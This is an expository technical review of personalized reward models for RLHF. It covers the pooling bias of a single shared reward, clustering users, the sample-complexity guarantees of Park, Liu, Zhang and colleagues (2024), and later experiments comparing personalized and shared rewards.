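# Personalized reward models for RLHF: the approach of Kaiqing Zhang and co-authors

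## Why one reward model may not fit everyone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that gives answers people want. The usual version learns one standard of what a good answer is and applies it to everybody. But people disagree about tone and length as well as politics, so personalized RLHF tries to learn what each person, or each kind of person, would like. This is hard mostly because any one person gives so little feedback. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed two ways to learn from so little feedback and proved bounds on how much each one needs.

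### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* describes RLHF as collecting preference data, training a reward model on the data, and then optimizing a base model against that reward. To provide the data, a person usually reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Developers gather thousands of these comparisons from many people and use them to fit the reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, high if people would like the response and low if they would not. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Researchers call the result a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions (here, responses). People give no more feedback once the reward model is trained, so any mistake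 it makes about what they like passes directly into the policy.

Comparisons are choices and a reward is a number, so the fitting step needs an assumption about how one produces the other. Write r_i(A) for the reward that user i attaches to response A, leaving out the prompt because it is the same for both responses. Park and colleagues assume that

P(user i prefers A to B) = Φ(r_i(A) − r_i(B)),

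where Φ is an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability, with Φ(0) = 1/2. If Φ is the sigmoid, Φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), this is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A difference of 1 then means that the user picks A 73% of the time, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 4 means 98%. Only differences count: adding 10 to every reward changes no choice. The model also expects people to be inconsistent. Someone who values A above B by 2 will still pick B about one time in eight.

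Developers normally fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the one that makes people's actual choices most probable. For a single pair of responses, using the sigmoid, the fitted reward difference is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons that A won.

In standard RLHF, developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward function r, the shared reward, with no subscript i. This amounts to assuming that all users have the same rewards and that any disagreement among them is noise.

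### What pooling does to a divided crowd

Suppose that 70% of users value response A above response B by 2, and the other 30% value B above A by 2. Majority users pick A 88% of the time and minority users pick it 12% of the time, so in the pooled data A wins 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 65% of comparisons. Under the formula, the shared reward for A is then about 0.63 higher than for B, which understates the majority's preference by more than two thirds and gets the minority's backwards. The resulting prediction that each user picks A 65% of the time is wrong for both groups.

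A policy tuned on this reward will lean towards A for everyone, and a minority user who gets A is worse off by 2 than with B. Collecting more comparisons from the same crowd does not remove this error, which statisticians call bias, because the estimate settles on 0.63 as the data grow.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint in general terms in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They argue that standard RLHF averages over people's differences, which leads to inaccurate rewards and poor performance for subgroups. They are right about the subgroups, but the shared reward isn't even an accurate average. The average preference in the example is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.8 in favour of A, and the shared reward does not recover it. The gap can be much larger. If 70% of users value A above B by 1 while 30% value B above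 A by 10, the average favours B by 2.3, yet A still wins 51% of the pooled comparisons and the shared reward puts A narrowly ahead. This happens because once a person picks the same response every time, a stronger preference doesn't change the data.

With three responses, pooling users' comparisons can produce a reward model that contains no information about their preferences. For example, three groups of equal size might rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with each user's first, second and third choices worth 4, 2 and 0. If users judge each pair equally often, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 59% of comparisons. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best-fitting shared reward gives all three responses the same score, even though every user has a clear favourite.

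Pooled counts cannot show whether users disagree with one another. A 65% share for A could come from users who split 70/30 between preferring A and preferring B, with some noise in their answers, or from users who all weakly prefer A, by a reward difference of 0.63. Distinguishing the two cases requires more than one answer from the same person. Suppose a randomly chosen user answers the A-or-B question twice, with fresh noise each time. The two answers will match about 55% of the time if everyone shares the weak preference, and about 79% of the time if users are split. Personalizing therefore requires several comparisons from each person and a record of who made each one.

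### The trouble with fitting each user alone

Fitting a separate reward model to each user's comparisons removes this bias, but with few comparisons the estimates depend heavily on chance. Suppose one of the minority users above, whose true preference is 2 in favour of B, compares A and B ten times. If A wins once, the fitted difference is 2.2 in favour of B. If A wins three times, it is 0.85. If A never wins, which happens 28% of the time, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so the estimate is infinite. Statisticians call this kind of error, which comes from the luck of a small sample, variance. It shrinks slowly with more data. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such an error, is about 1 with ten comparisons here and about 0.1 with a thousand.

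In practice, each user gives little feedback, and every comparison involves a new prompt and new responses. The reward model also has to score responses the user has never seen. It computes these scores from a feature vector, the list of d numbers a pre-trained language model uses to encode a prompt and a response, and d can be in the thousands. If a user has made fifty comparisons and the reward model has to set a weight for each number, many different sets of weights will reproduce all fifty choices but give quite different scores to other responses.

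Whether the bias from pooling is worse than the variance from fitting each user separately depends on how much users' preferences differ and how many comparisons each user has made. In the 70/30 example, the shared reward is wrong by 2.63 for a minority user, and a separate fit to even ten of that user's comparisons of the pair would usually be closer to the truth. But if half the users value A above B by 1 and the other half by 1.4, the pooled estimate is 1.19, which is wrong by about 0.2 for everyone. A user would have to compare that pair about 140 times before the standard error of a separate fit fell to that size. For most purposes, a shared reward serves these users better, even though their preferences differ.

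The personalization half of the paper proposes two approaches that fall between fitting one reward model to everyone and fitting a separate one to each user. In the first, the algorithm learns a shared representation, a compressed description of responses, from everybody's comparisons, and then estimates only a short list of weights for each user. In the second, it sorts users into groups with similar tastes and fits one reward model per group. Park and colleagues describe the aim as a trade-off between bias from differing preferences and variance from having less data for each model. Both approaches reduce variance by using other people's comparisons, and limit bias by leaving some room for users' reward models to differ. The researchers prove a sample complexity guarantee for both approaches, which states how many comparisons are enough for the learned policy to come within a given distance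 of a good one. The other half of the paper combines people's preferences into one model and deals with people who give untruthful feedback to sway it.

### The paper and its neighbours

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* first appeared on 30 April 2024, under a title that began "Principled RLHF". The authors were then Chanwoo Park (first author), Mingyang Liu, Kaiqing Zhang and Asuman Ozdaglar. A revision on 27 May 2024 shortened the title and added Dingwen Kong as an author. The paper was in the programme of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

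The paper's arguments are the joint work of five authors, four of whom gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as their affiliation. The fifth, Zhang, is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Maryland, College Park. Zhang's profile at UMIACS, the university's institute for advanced computer studies, describes research at the intersection of machine learning, reinforcement learning, game theory and control theory, with an emphasis on systems of many interacting agents. Zhang's CV lists a postdoctoral post at MIT in 2021 and 2022 with Ozdaglar as one of the hosts, and Park's home page names Ozdaglar as doctoral advisor and Zhang as a close collaborator. The news list on Zhang's own page, which runs to June 2025, covers many other papers but not this one.

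Several groups were working on the same problem that spring. Li, Lipton and Leqi had released the first version of *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* on 6 February 2024. They train a model of the user jointly with either a reward model or the language model itself. For the second option, they adapt Direct Preference Optimization, a method that tunes a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. To test their approach, they fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on text summaries that came with people's preferences and information about who had expressed them. The personalized versions matched individual preferences better than versions without personalization. This is evidence that the idea can work on real feedback, but it does not establish how many comparisons a developer should collect per user, which is the kind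 of question a sample complexity guarantee addresses.

Chakraborty and colleagues, in their paper on MaxMin-RLHF, also start from the claim that a single reward cannot represent a divided population. They learn a separate reward for each of several groups, then tune one policy for everybody, choosing the one that maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. In the 70/30 example, suppose the preferred response is worth 2 to a user and the other response 0. A policy that always gives A yields 2 for the majority and 0 for the minority, an average of 1.4. The max-min policy gives A and B half the time each, so every user gets 1 on average. With a correct reward model for each user, and a policy to go with it, everyone gets 2. Personalization therefore avoids the loss that max-min spreads across users, but a developer who can deploy only one model still needs some rule of this kind.

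Zhong and colleagues' work is the closest mathematically to that of Park and colleagues. Their paper on multi-party RLHF learns several people's rewards together, assuming the rewards share a common structure, and proves sample complexity bounds. It then combines the rewards through a social welfare function, a formula that turns many people's rewards into one measure of how well the group is doing, and it too ends with a policy for the group. Its analysis assumes that rewards are linear in known features. Park and colleagues allow the shared representation to be a more general function of the features, and they prove guarantees for a separate policy for each user. Other researchers in the spring of 2024 shared their worry about a single reward and the idea of pooling data across users. Park and colleagues present their contribution as the guarantees for personalized policies, learned through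 a shared representation or clusters of users, and the treatment of untruthful feedback in the other half of the paper.

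## Grouping users and fitting one reward model per group

Park and colleagues think it may be impractical to tune a separate language model to each user's reward model. Their second method therefore sorts the N users into K groups, with K smaller than N, and tunes one language model per group. The algorithm infers the groups from users' choices alone, without labels such as age or nationality.

### Choosing the groups

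The procedure, Algorithm 3 in the paper, starts from the shared representation that the first method learns. This is a function, common to all users, that compresses the d numbers in a feature vector to k numbers, with k much smaller than d. In that per-user method, a user's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the k numbers, and the k weights make up the user vector. With the representation fixed, a clustered reward model, which serves a whole group, is likewise just a list of k weights. The algorithm looks for the K lists, θ_1 to θ_K, that maximize

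Σ_i max_g Σ_j log P(user i's choice j, given weights θ_g).

The inner sum measures how well one list of weights explains user i's choices. The maximum takes the score of the best list for each user, and the outer sum adds these scores across users. The algorithm then assigns each user to the group whose weights best explain their choices and picks, for each group, the policy with the highest expected reward under that group's weights. Park and colleagues took the idea from a 2020 paper by Mansour, Mohri, Ro and Suresh on federated learning, in which many devices train a model without sending their raw data to a central server.

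If the groups' rewards were already known, assigning users to groups would be easy. In the earlier 70/30 example, one comparison would put a user in the wrong group 12% of the time, three comparisons 4% of the time, and five about 1%. But the algorithm has to learn the rewards and the groups from the same choices, and with few comparisons it can treat random variation in those choices as a difference in preferences. Suppose every user weakly prefers A, by a reward difference of 0.63, and answers once. About 65% pick A and 35% pick B. With K = 2, the best fit puts these two sets of users in separate groups and gives the groups opposite preferences as strong as the model allows, even though all the users have the same preference.

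Finding the best lists is also hard computationally, because the best weights depend on who is in each group and the best groups depend on the weights. Park and colleagues therefore wrote a practical version, ClusterDPO (Algorithm 6), which replaces the reward models with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model. The steps are:

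1. Pick K users at random and tune one copy of the language model on each one's comparisons.
2. Draw K users at random and assign each to the copy that best fits that user's comparisons.
3. Train each copy for a few steps on the comparisons of the drawn users who have just joined it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then assign every user to the best-fitting copy.

The result can depend on which starting users are drawn. In the 70/30 example with K = 2, both starting users come from the same group 58% of the time, and later rounds may not correct this. The paper's guarantee applies to Algorithm 3, not ClusterDPO, and assumes that the algorithm finds the best possible lists.

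### The trade-off in the guarantee

The guarantee, Theorem 3.4, needs a measure of how much a user disagrees with the rest of their group. Park and colleagues use label discrepancy, which they adapted from work on learning from data that drifts over time. Take any reward model under consideration, compute the average log-probability it gives to the choices in one set of comparisons, and do the same for another set. The label discrepancy is the largest gap between the two averages that any of the reward models produces:

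disc(D_1, D_2) = max_r | E_{D_1}[log P_r(choice)] − E_{D_2}[log P_r(choice)] |.

For a single pair of responses, with the sigmoid, the discrepancy is the difference in how often the two sets favour A, multiplied by the largest reward difference the models allow. If that limit is 4, the average discrepancy between a user and the pool in the 70/30 example is 1.28, and splitting users into the two true groups reduces it to zero. In the milder example, where users value A above B by either 1 or 1.4, the average discrepancy is only 0.14 before any split.

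A user's value gap is how much less reward that user gets from the learned policy than from a competing policy, such as the best one for that user. Theorem 3.4 bounds the average value gap across users in terms of N_p, the number of comparisons each user makes. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with some terms gathered together,

average value gap ≤ cκ · (V + E + D²)^(1/4),

where

- V = [kK·log(N_p/k) + log(2K/δ)] / N_p is the variance term, the cost of estimating K lists of k weights and placing users in groups
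- E is mainly the error in the shared representation, which everyone's comparisons help to reduce
- D is the average label discrepancy between each user and that user's group
- c is an unspecified constant, and κ is a factor that grows with the range of possible rewards.

More groups raise V and, if the algorithm chooses them well, lower D. With K = 1, everybody has the same list of weights, which is the shared reward. The theorem therefore suggests splitting the pool when disagreement within it causes more error than the extra noise would. If k = 10 and each user has made 1,000 comparisons, going from one group to two adds about 0.05 to V. Splitting looks worthwhile in the 70/30 example, where it removes 1.64 from D², but not in the milder example, where it can remove at most 0.02.

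A developer can't use this directly to choose K, because the K that minimizes the theorem's upper bound may not minimize the actual loss. D also depends on users' true choice probabilities, which are unknown. And the bound is far too loose to predict performance. If rewards lie between −2 and 2, κ is about 57 and no value gap can exceed 4. Even with c = 1, two perfectly uniform groups and no representation error, each user would have to make about 11 million comparisons before the bound fell below 4. A sensible developer would choose K by testing how well each option predicts comparisons left out of training.

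### Weaknesses of the guarantee

This bound has a fourth root where the bound for the per-user method, Theorem 3.1, has a square root. Halving the part that depends on data therefore takes about 16 times as many comparisons here, compared with about 4 times as many for the per-user method. The extra root comes from the proof, in which Park and colleagues first bound how much worse the groups' reward models fit people's choices than individual ones would. That loss shrinks only as 1/√N_p, and it limits the squared error in the rewards, so bounding the value gap takes another square root.

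The kK/N_p part of V also stays the same as more users join. If the developer knew the groups in advance, each group would have about N·N_p/K comparisons to estimate k weights, and one would expect an error of order kK/(N·N_p). The proof loses the factor of N because it has to allow for every possible assignment of users to groups. Some loss is unavoidable, since new users don't help to assign an existing user to a group, but the bound exaggerates it. With K = 1, all users are in one group, so none need assigning, yet the term is still k/N_p. With K = N, Algorithm 3 fits the same weights as the per-user method, yet V is of order kN/N_p, which is N times the corresponding term in Theorem 3.1.

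The third weakness is that the clustering method assumes the comparisons cover every policy, including bad ones, which is a strong assumption for real data. The per-user method uses pessimism: among the reward models that still fit the data, it assumes the least favourable one and picks the policy that does best under it. Its comparisons therefore only have to represent the responses of the policy that the learned one competes with. Park and colleagues leave pessimism out of the clustering method because they would have to apply it to every possible grouping. If people never compared a certain odd kind of response, a reward model might overrate it, and nothing in Algorithm 3 would discourage a policy from producing it.

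The theorem also assumes user diversity, meaning that users' weights span all k directions, which can conflict with clustering. If users fell into K types, with identical tastes within each type, their weights would span at most K directions, and the assumption would fail whenever K was smaller than k. For the theorem to cover such a population, the developer would need a representation with at most K dimensions.

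### Whether comparisons can reveal the groups

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that the data may not determine the groups at all, however many people take part. They assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights β that vary between users. If each user makes only one two-way comparison, their choices don't reveal how β is distributed across the population. They prove this with an example in which half the users have weights β and the other half have −β. Every pair of responses then splits 50/50, however strong the users' preferences are, and the data look the same as if every user were indifferent.

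Letting each user choose among three responses solves this. Suppose half the users value three responses at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pair still splits evenly. But when users pick their favourite of the three, the middle response wins only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. In general, one choice per user among three or more options identifies the distribution of β, by a theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and co-authors. The theorem assumes infinitely many users and linear rewards. It also requires that the distribution not have very heavy tails, that the features vary in every direction around zero, and that the options people see be unrelated to their tastes.

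Chidambaram and colleagues say their negative result holds for any finite number of two-way comparisons per user, but their proof covers only one. Their example fails with a second comparison, because two answers from the same person about the same pair agree more often when people have strong tastes than when they are indifferent. Two comparisons per user are enough to identify the whole distribution of β under the theorem's other conditions. Single answers determine the averages of odd powers of β, pairs of answers from one person determine the averages of even powers, and together these determine the distribution. The problem is therefore most serious when developers have only one comparison per person or don't record who made which comparison. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) contains a related proof for anonymous two-way comparisons, which reveal the overall preference on each question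 but not the reasons for disagreement.

None of this conflicts with Theorem 3.4. The theorem requires a record of each user's comparisons, and its bound is uninformative when N_p is 1. It also limits lost reward without guaranteeing that the true groups are recovered, so confusing two groups with similar tastes loses little reward. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that enough varied two-way comparisons can identify a single user's β. They consider this impractical because the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of features, which can be very large. A shared representation weakens that objection, since it leaves only k weights to learn per user.

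Their own algorithm, EM-DPO, also trains K copies of a language model, but it computes each user's probability of belonging to each group, based on the group's current size and how well that group's copy predicts the user's choices. It then retrains every copy on everyone's comparisons, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats. If a user in the 70/30 example has answered once and picked B, EM-DPO with the correct rewards would give that user a 76% probability of being in the minority group and 24% of being in the majority, while ClusterDPO would put the user entirely in the minority group. This makes EM-DPO less prone to treating one noisy answer as a firm preference, though it can still settle on a poor solution if it starts badly. EM-DPO can also use choices among three or more responses.

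Chidambaram and colleagues tested it on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one choice per user. For the two opposite personalities, accuracy was 58% on both with three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% with two-way choices. For the third, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices (63%) than with two-way choices (65%). Models trained with the true labels and plenty of data reached 71% to 77%, so three-way choices recovered only part of the missing accuracy. In a second test, on simulated users from four countries who each answered 32 polling questions, accuracy weighted by country size was 74.2% for EM-DPO and 73.9% for a single model. Neither test included Park and colleagues' algorithm. The "Cluster DPO" baseline is a different method, which groups users by the text of their responses.

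### Grouping real annotators

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried a version of the clustering idea on real people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open language model, together with a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 annotators, and used these lists to sort the annotators into two groups. They fitted a reward model to each group, using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. The shared reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two group models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time.

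This is weak evidence for grouping. Guessing would score 50%, the paper gives no margin of error, and it doesn't report how the shared reward did on each group separately. The groups may also be mostly noise. The highest similarity the paper reports between two annotators' 16-number lists is 0.45. With 21 random lists, about seven of the 210 pairs would be more similar than that. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary.

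When a developer already knows which group each annotator belongs to, a minority group with few comparisons can benefit from the other groups' data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) trains a common layer of the reward model on all groups' comparisons and gives each group its own weights on top. Like MaxMin-RLHF, the method then tunes one policy to serve the worst-off group, but its win rate was up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's.

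## How personalized and shared rewards compare in tests

Park and colleagues tested both of their methods on real people's choices, using two language models. Both methods beat a shared reward with one of the models. But the test covered only five people, each of whom made thousands of comparisons. Later work on the same dataset suggests that these people agreed too often for personalization to help much, and that personalization helps far more when people's tastes conflict.

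### The 2024 experiment

The experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. Workers had compared pairs of summaries, and each comparison includes the worker's ID. Park and colleagues took the five workers with the most comparisons and sampled 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for testing. They built reward models from GPT-J 6B and LLaMA 3 8B, starting from versions that could already summarize Reddit posts.

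Zhang and co-authors added a final linear layer to each language model to represent individual reward functions. In the version with a "general" representation, they froze the first 70% of the model's layers and trained the rest. In the "linear" version, they froze the whole language model and trained only the added layer. They compared a shared reward model with personalized models and with clustered models that used two clusters. They measured accuracy as the share of test comparisons in which a reward model gave the higher reward to the summary the worker chose.

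Park and colleagues ran each method three times. With LLaMA 3 8B and the general representation, the personalized and the clustered reward models were both more accurate than the shared one. A t-test gave p below 0.006, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear less than 0.6% of the time if the methods were equally good. They report no such result for GPT-J. Personalizing also worked better with the general representation than with the linear one, so they conclude that training only a final layer is not enough.

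The t-test compares three runs per method, so it mainly shows that the gap is larger than the variation between training runs. It can't show that five other workers would produce the same gap.

The workers had also made far more comparisons than the users who make personalization hard. At a minute each, 5,373 comparisons would take about 90 hours. The main reason to share data between users is to reduce variance, which should be much less of a problem for these workers than for someone who has made fifty comparisons. The experiment also had no baseline that fitted a completely separate model to each worker. It therefore shows that one reward model for everyone was not the best choice, but it doesn't show that the workers benefited from each other's data.

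The experiment also does not test the paper's guarantee for the per-user method. That guarantee requires diverse users, but the user vectors of five people can span at most five directions, and the layers of these language models output thousands of numbers. Park and colleagues also left out pessimism, citing the computation it requires. Pessimism means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward model still consistent with the data. It could not have changed this result, because it affects the choice of policy and this experiment stopped at the reward models. The only generated summaries in the paper illustrate its other half, on combining rewards.

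### A rerun with low-rank adaptation

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, repeated the experiment with a new method and included the 2024 method as a baseline. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. The developer freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer entries between them. In Liu and colleagues' version, all users share one thin matrix, B, and each user i has their own copy of the other, W_i:

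Θ_i = Θ_init + B·W_i.

Here Θ_init is the starting weight matrix and Θ_i is user i's version of it. B fixes k directions in which the weights can change, and W_i determines how they change for that user.

The aim is to relax an assumption. Park and colleagues assume that every user's true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the same k numbers. Liu and colleagues let users differ in other ways too, and add the misfit to the bound:

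value gap for user i ≤ c · √(V + √(Σ_tail/N)/ν + b_i).

V is a variance term that shrinks as each user makes more comparisons. Σ_tail measures how much of the difference between users lies outside the best k directions, and b_i measures how badly those directions fit user i. Both are zero if k directions are enough for everyone. ν measures how much users differ along the weakest of the k directions. The bound gets worse as ν falls, so something like user diversity still matters.

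This flexibility requires more parameters per user. W_i has k × d_2 entries, where d_2 is the width of the weight matrix, while a user vector in the 2024 method has k. Liu and colleagues calculate that, once there are many users, the number of comparisons each user must make grows with k·d_2 under their method and with k under the 2024 one.

They used the same rule to select workers, the same number of comparisons per worker, and the same two base models. With LLaMA 3 8B, their method reached 74.65% accuracy, against 73.25% for what they call the state of the art. With GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. They tested the 2024 method, a single LoRA for all workers, and a separate LoRA for each worker as baselines, but do not say which one produced the lower figures.

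These gains are small. Out of 6,190 test comparisons, they mean about 87 more correct predictions with LLaMA 3 and 50 more with GPT-J. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the GPT-J result could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also tried three variants of their method, and a different one won on each base model, which slightly inflates the best score. Switching the base model from GPT-J to LLaMA 3 raised accuracy by over 7 points, about five times the gain from the new method.

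Both winning variants first train one LoRA on everyone's comparisons, then let the workers' models diverge. With GPT-J, the winning variant used two of its three passes through the data for this pooled stage. Pooling may have helped because most of what the reward models had to learn was common to all five workers.

When Liu and colleagues reran the 2024 method, they froze the first 70% of the layers and treated the rest as each worker's personal part. Park and colleagues don't make clear whether they did the same in the original experiment. If they did, their personalized reward models shared only frozen layers, which weren't trained on anyone's comparisons, so the method came close to fitting a separate model to each worker's comparisons.

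### How much the users disagree

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. The first, TL;DR, included the five most active workers, as in the 2024 experiment. The other two use simulated users. Personal-LLM simulates them with eight existing reward models, while P-SOUPS gives them opposing preferences for the expertise, informativeness and style of a response. For each dataset, Dong and colleagues measured how often users disagreed and how often each user sided with the majority.

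| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users opposed the majority | How often each user matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

The last column shows how well a shared reward could do. On TL;DR, one that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81–87% of the time for each worker, while Liu and colleagues' best models averaged about 75%. Unless the pairs that several workers judged were unusually easy, much of the models' error comes from failing to predict what the workers agree on, which a better shared reward could fix.

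People's inconsistency is another limit, since no model can reliably predict choices that a person would not repeat. Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%, a figure they take from survey research, not from data on these workers. If that figure is about right, a perfect personalized reward model would beat a perfect shared one on TL;DR by only 3 to 9 points.

On P-SOUPS, no shared reward can average more than 59% accuracy. A personalized reward model could in principle reach 100%, because the simulated users never contradict themselves.

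On TL;DR, every method but one did about equally well, including the shared reward. In the exception, a language model was given the user's three most relevant past choices and asked to predict the next one, and it did little better than guessing on all of the datasets. On P-SOUPS, where personalizing helped most, the methods differed from each other by up to 36%, which is not the same as the gain over a shared reward. The TL;DR result does not contradict the 2024 paper's p-value, because a small difference can be statistically significant.

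Neither of Park and colleagues' methods was among the eight. The most similar one tested was Li, Lipton and Leqi's, which trains a model of the user together with a common reward model. It was the most accurate on all three datasets. A separate reward model for each user came second, at most 6% behind. Learning from other users therefore helped, but when tastes conflicted, much of the gain came from not using one reward model for everyone.

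Better general-purpose models do not remove the need for personal feedback when preferences are personal. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict the preferences of particular users. In April 2026, the best general model it tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any domain, although a near-perfect score is attainable. Larger models were not reliably better. The 7-billion-parameter internlm2 reward model outscored the 20-billion-parameter version in all three domains, by 3 to 8 points.

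### Minority users and side effects

A method can have a high average and still serve some users badly. One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared reward predictably failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate reward model captured them well. Li, Lipton and Leqi's method captured them only partly, even though it had the best average. Learning from other users' choices seems to have pulled the minority user's model towards the majority. This is a drawback because users with unusual tastes have the most to gain from personalization.

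Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalizing a reward model damages its other abilities. They took a model that already judged safety and reasoning well, fine-tuned it separately for each user, and tested it again on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known right answers. Its scores hardly changed after training on TL;DR. Training on the simulated users made it much better at predicting their choices but lowered its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%.

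They call this loss a "personalization tax". The name may overstate the role of personalization, since fine-tuning a model on any narrow set of comparisons can make it forget other things, and the simulated preferences were about things like style, not safety. Isolating the effect of personalization would require fine-tuning a shared reward on the same comparisons and measuring how much less it lost.

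### Users who give little feedback

Dong and colleagues tested methods on new users with only 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each. At a minute per comparison, these would take a person between half an hour and five hours. The best method was Group Preference Optimization, which trains a small transformer on many users to predict a person's other choices from a few examples. On Personal-LLM, it came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on a user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared reward.

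This is good evidence that a few dozen comparisons can sometimes be enough, but the users were simulated and perfectly consistent. The same method failed to learn individual preferences on P-SOUPS, even with more data. Park and colleagues' own procedure for new users keeps the learned representation fixed and fits only a new user vector, but they did not test it.

One experiment in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used data from 42 people who chose between two options, each of which would give them one of two foods at random. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to predict a person's choice from 4, 8 or 16 of their other choices. With 16 choices, the model was 63.1% accurate for people unlike those in the training data. Accuracy rose to 70.5% when the model was also given the time each choice took, because a fast choice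 suggests a strong preference.

These numbers are weak evidence of how many comparisons a language model's users would need to make. The participants had already rated every food from −10 to 10, and the model had those ratings, which contain a lot of information about each person, before it received any choices. The paper's main experiments also don't include a shared reward for comparison.

Sun and colleagues go further and claim that without response times, adapting to unseen people in this way is impossible, however many choices the model is given. Their proof covers a simplified transformer that applies one fixed linear rule to a summary of the choices. The limit comes from that rule, because under the Bradley–Terry model, which they also assume, enough varied two-way comparisons from one person determine that person's weights.

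### What explains the different results

Disagreement among users is the best-supported explanation for why the gains vary. When Dong and colleagues ran the same methods on all three datasets, personalizing helped most where users agreed least. Part of this effect is unavoidable, because a shared reward cannot predict opposite choices from two people who see the same pair. The rest is less certain, because the datasets also differ in subject and in whether the users are real. Both datasets with large gains are simulated. In real data the gains have been small. They were about a point in the study of 21 annotators in the previous section, and too small to stand out among the five TL;DR workers in Dong and colleagues' test.

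The effect of having less data per user is mostly untested. In theory, a shared reward should catch up with personalized ones as comparisons become scarce, because variance grows. Dong and colleagues varied the amount of training data, and accuracy generally rose with it for the methods that could learn individual preferences at all. But none of these studies reduced real people's comparisons of text from thousands per person to dozens to find the point at which the shared reward does better.

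The effect of the number of users has been studied even less. A shared representation should help most when there are many users, since everyone's comparisons help to learn it. The 2024 experiment and Liu and colleagues' rerun each had five users, and the datasets that Dong and colleagues used had between five and eight. These tests cannot show whether the methods improve with thousands of users, as the theory predicts, or whether k directions become too few as more people with unusual preferences join.

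These accuracy figures measure how well a reward model predicts choices, not whether it leads to better responses. A mistake about two nearly equal summaries lowers accuracy as much as a mistake about a summary the user hates, so a one-point gain could matter a lot to users or hardly at all. A policy trained against a reward model also learns to produce responses that the model scores highly, including those it overrates. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that personalized reward models may be easier to exploit this way because they learn from limited and possibly narrow feedback. This worry is reasonable, but the paper does not present it as a test result. Li, Lipton and Leqi's results with tuned language models are some evidence that the gains can carry over to responses.
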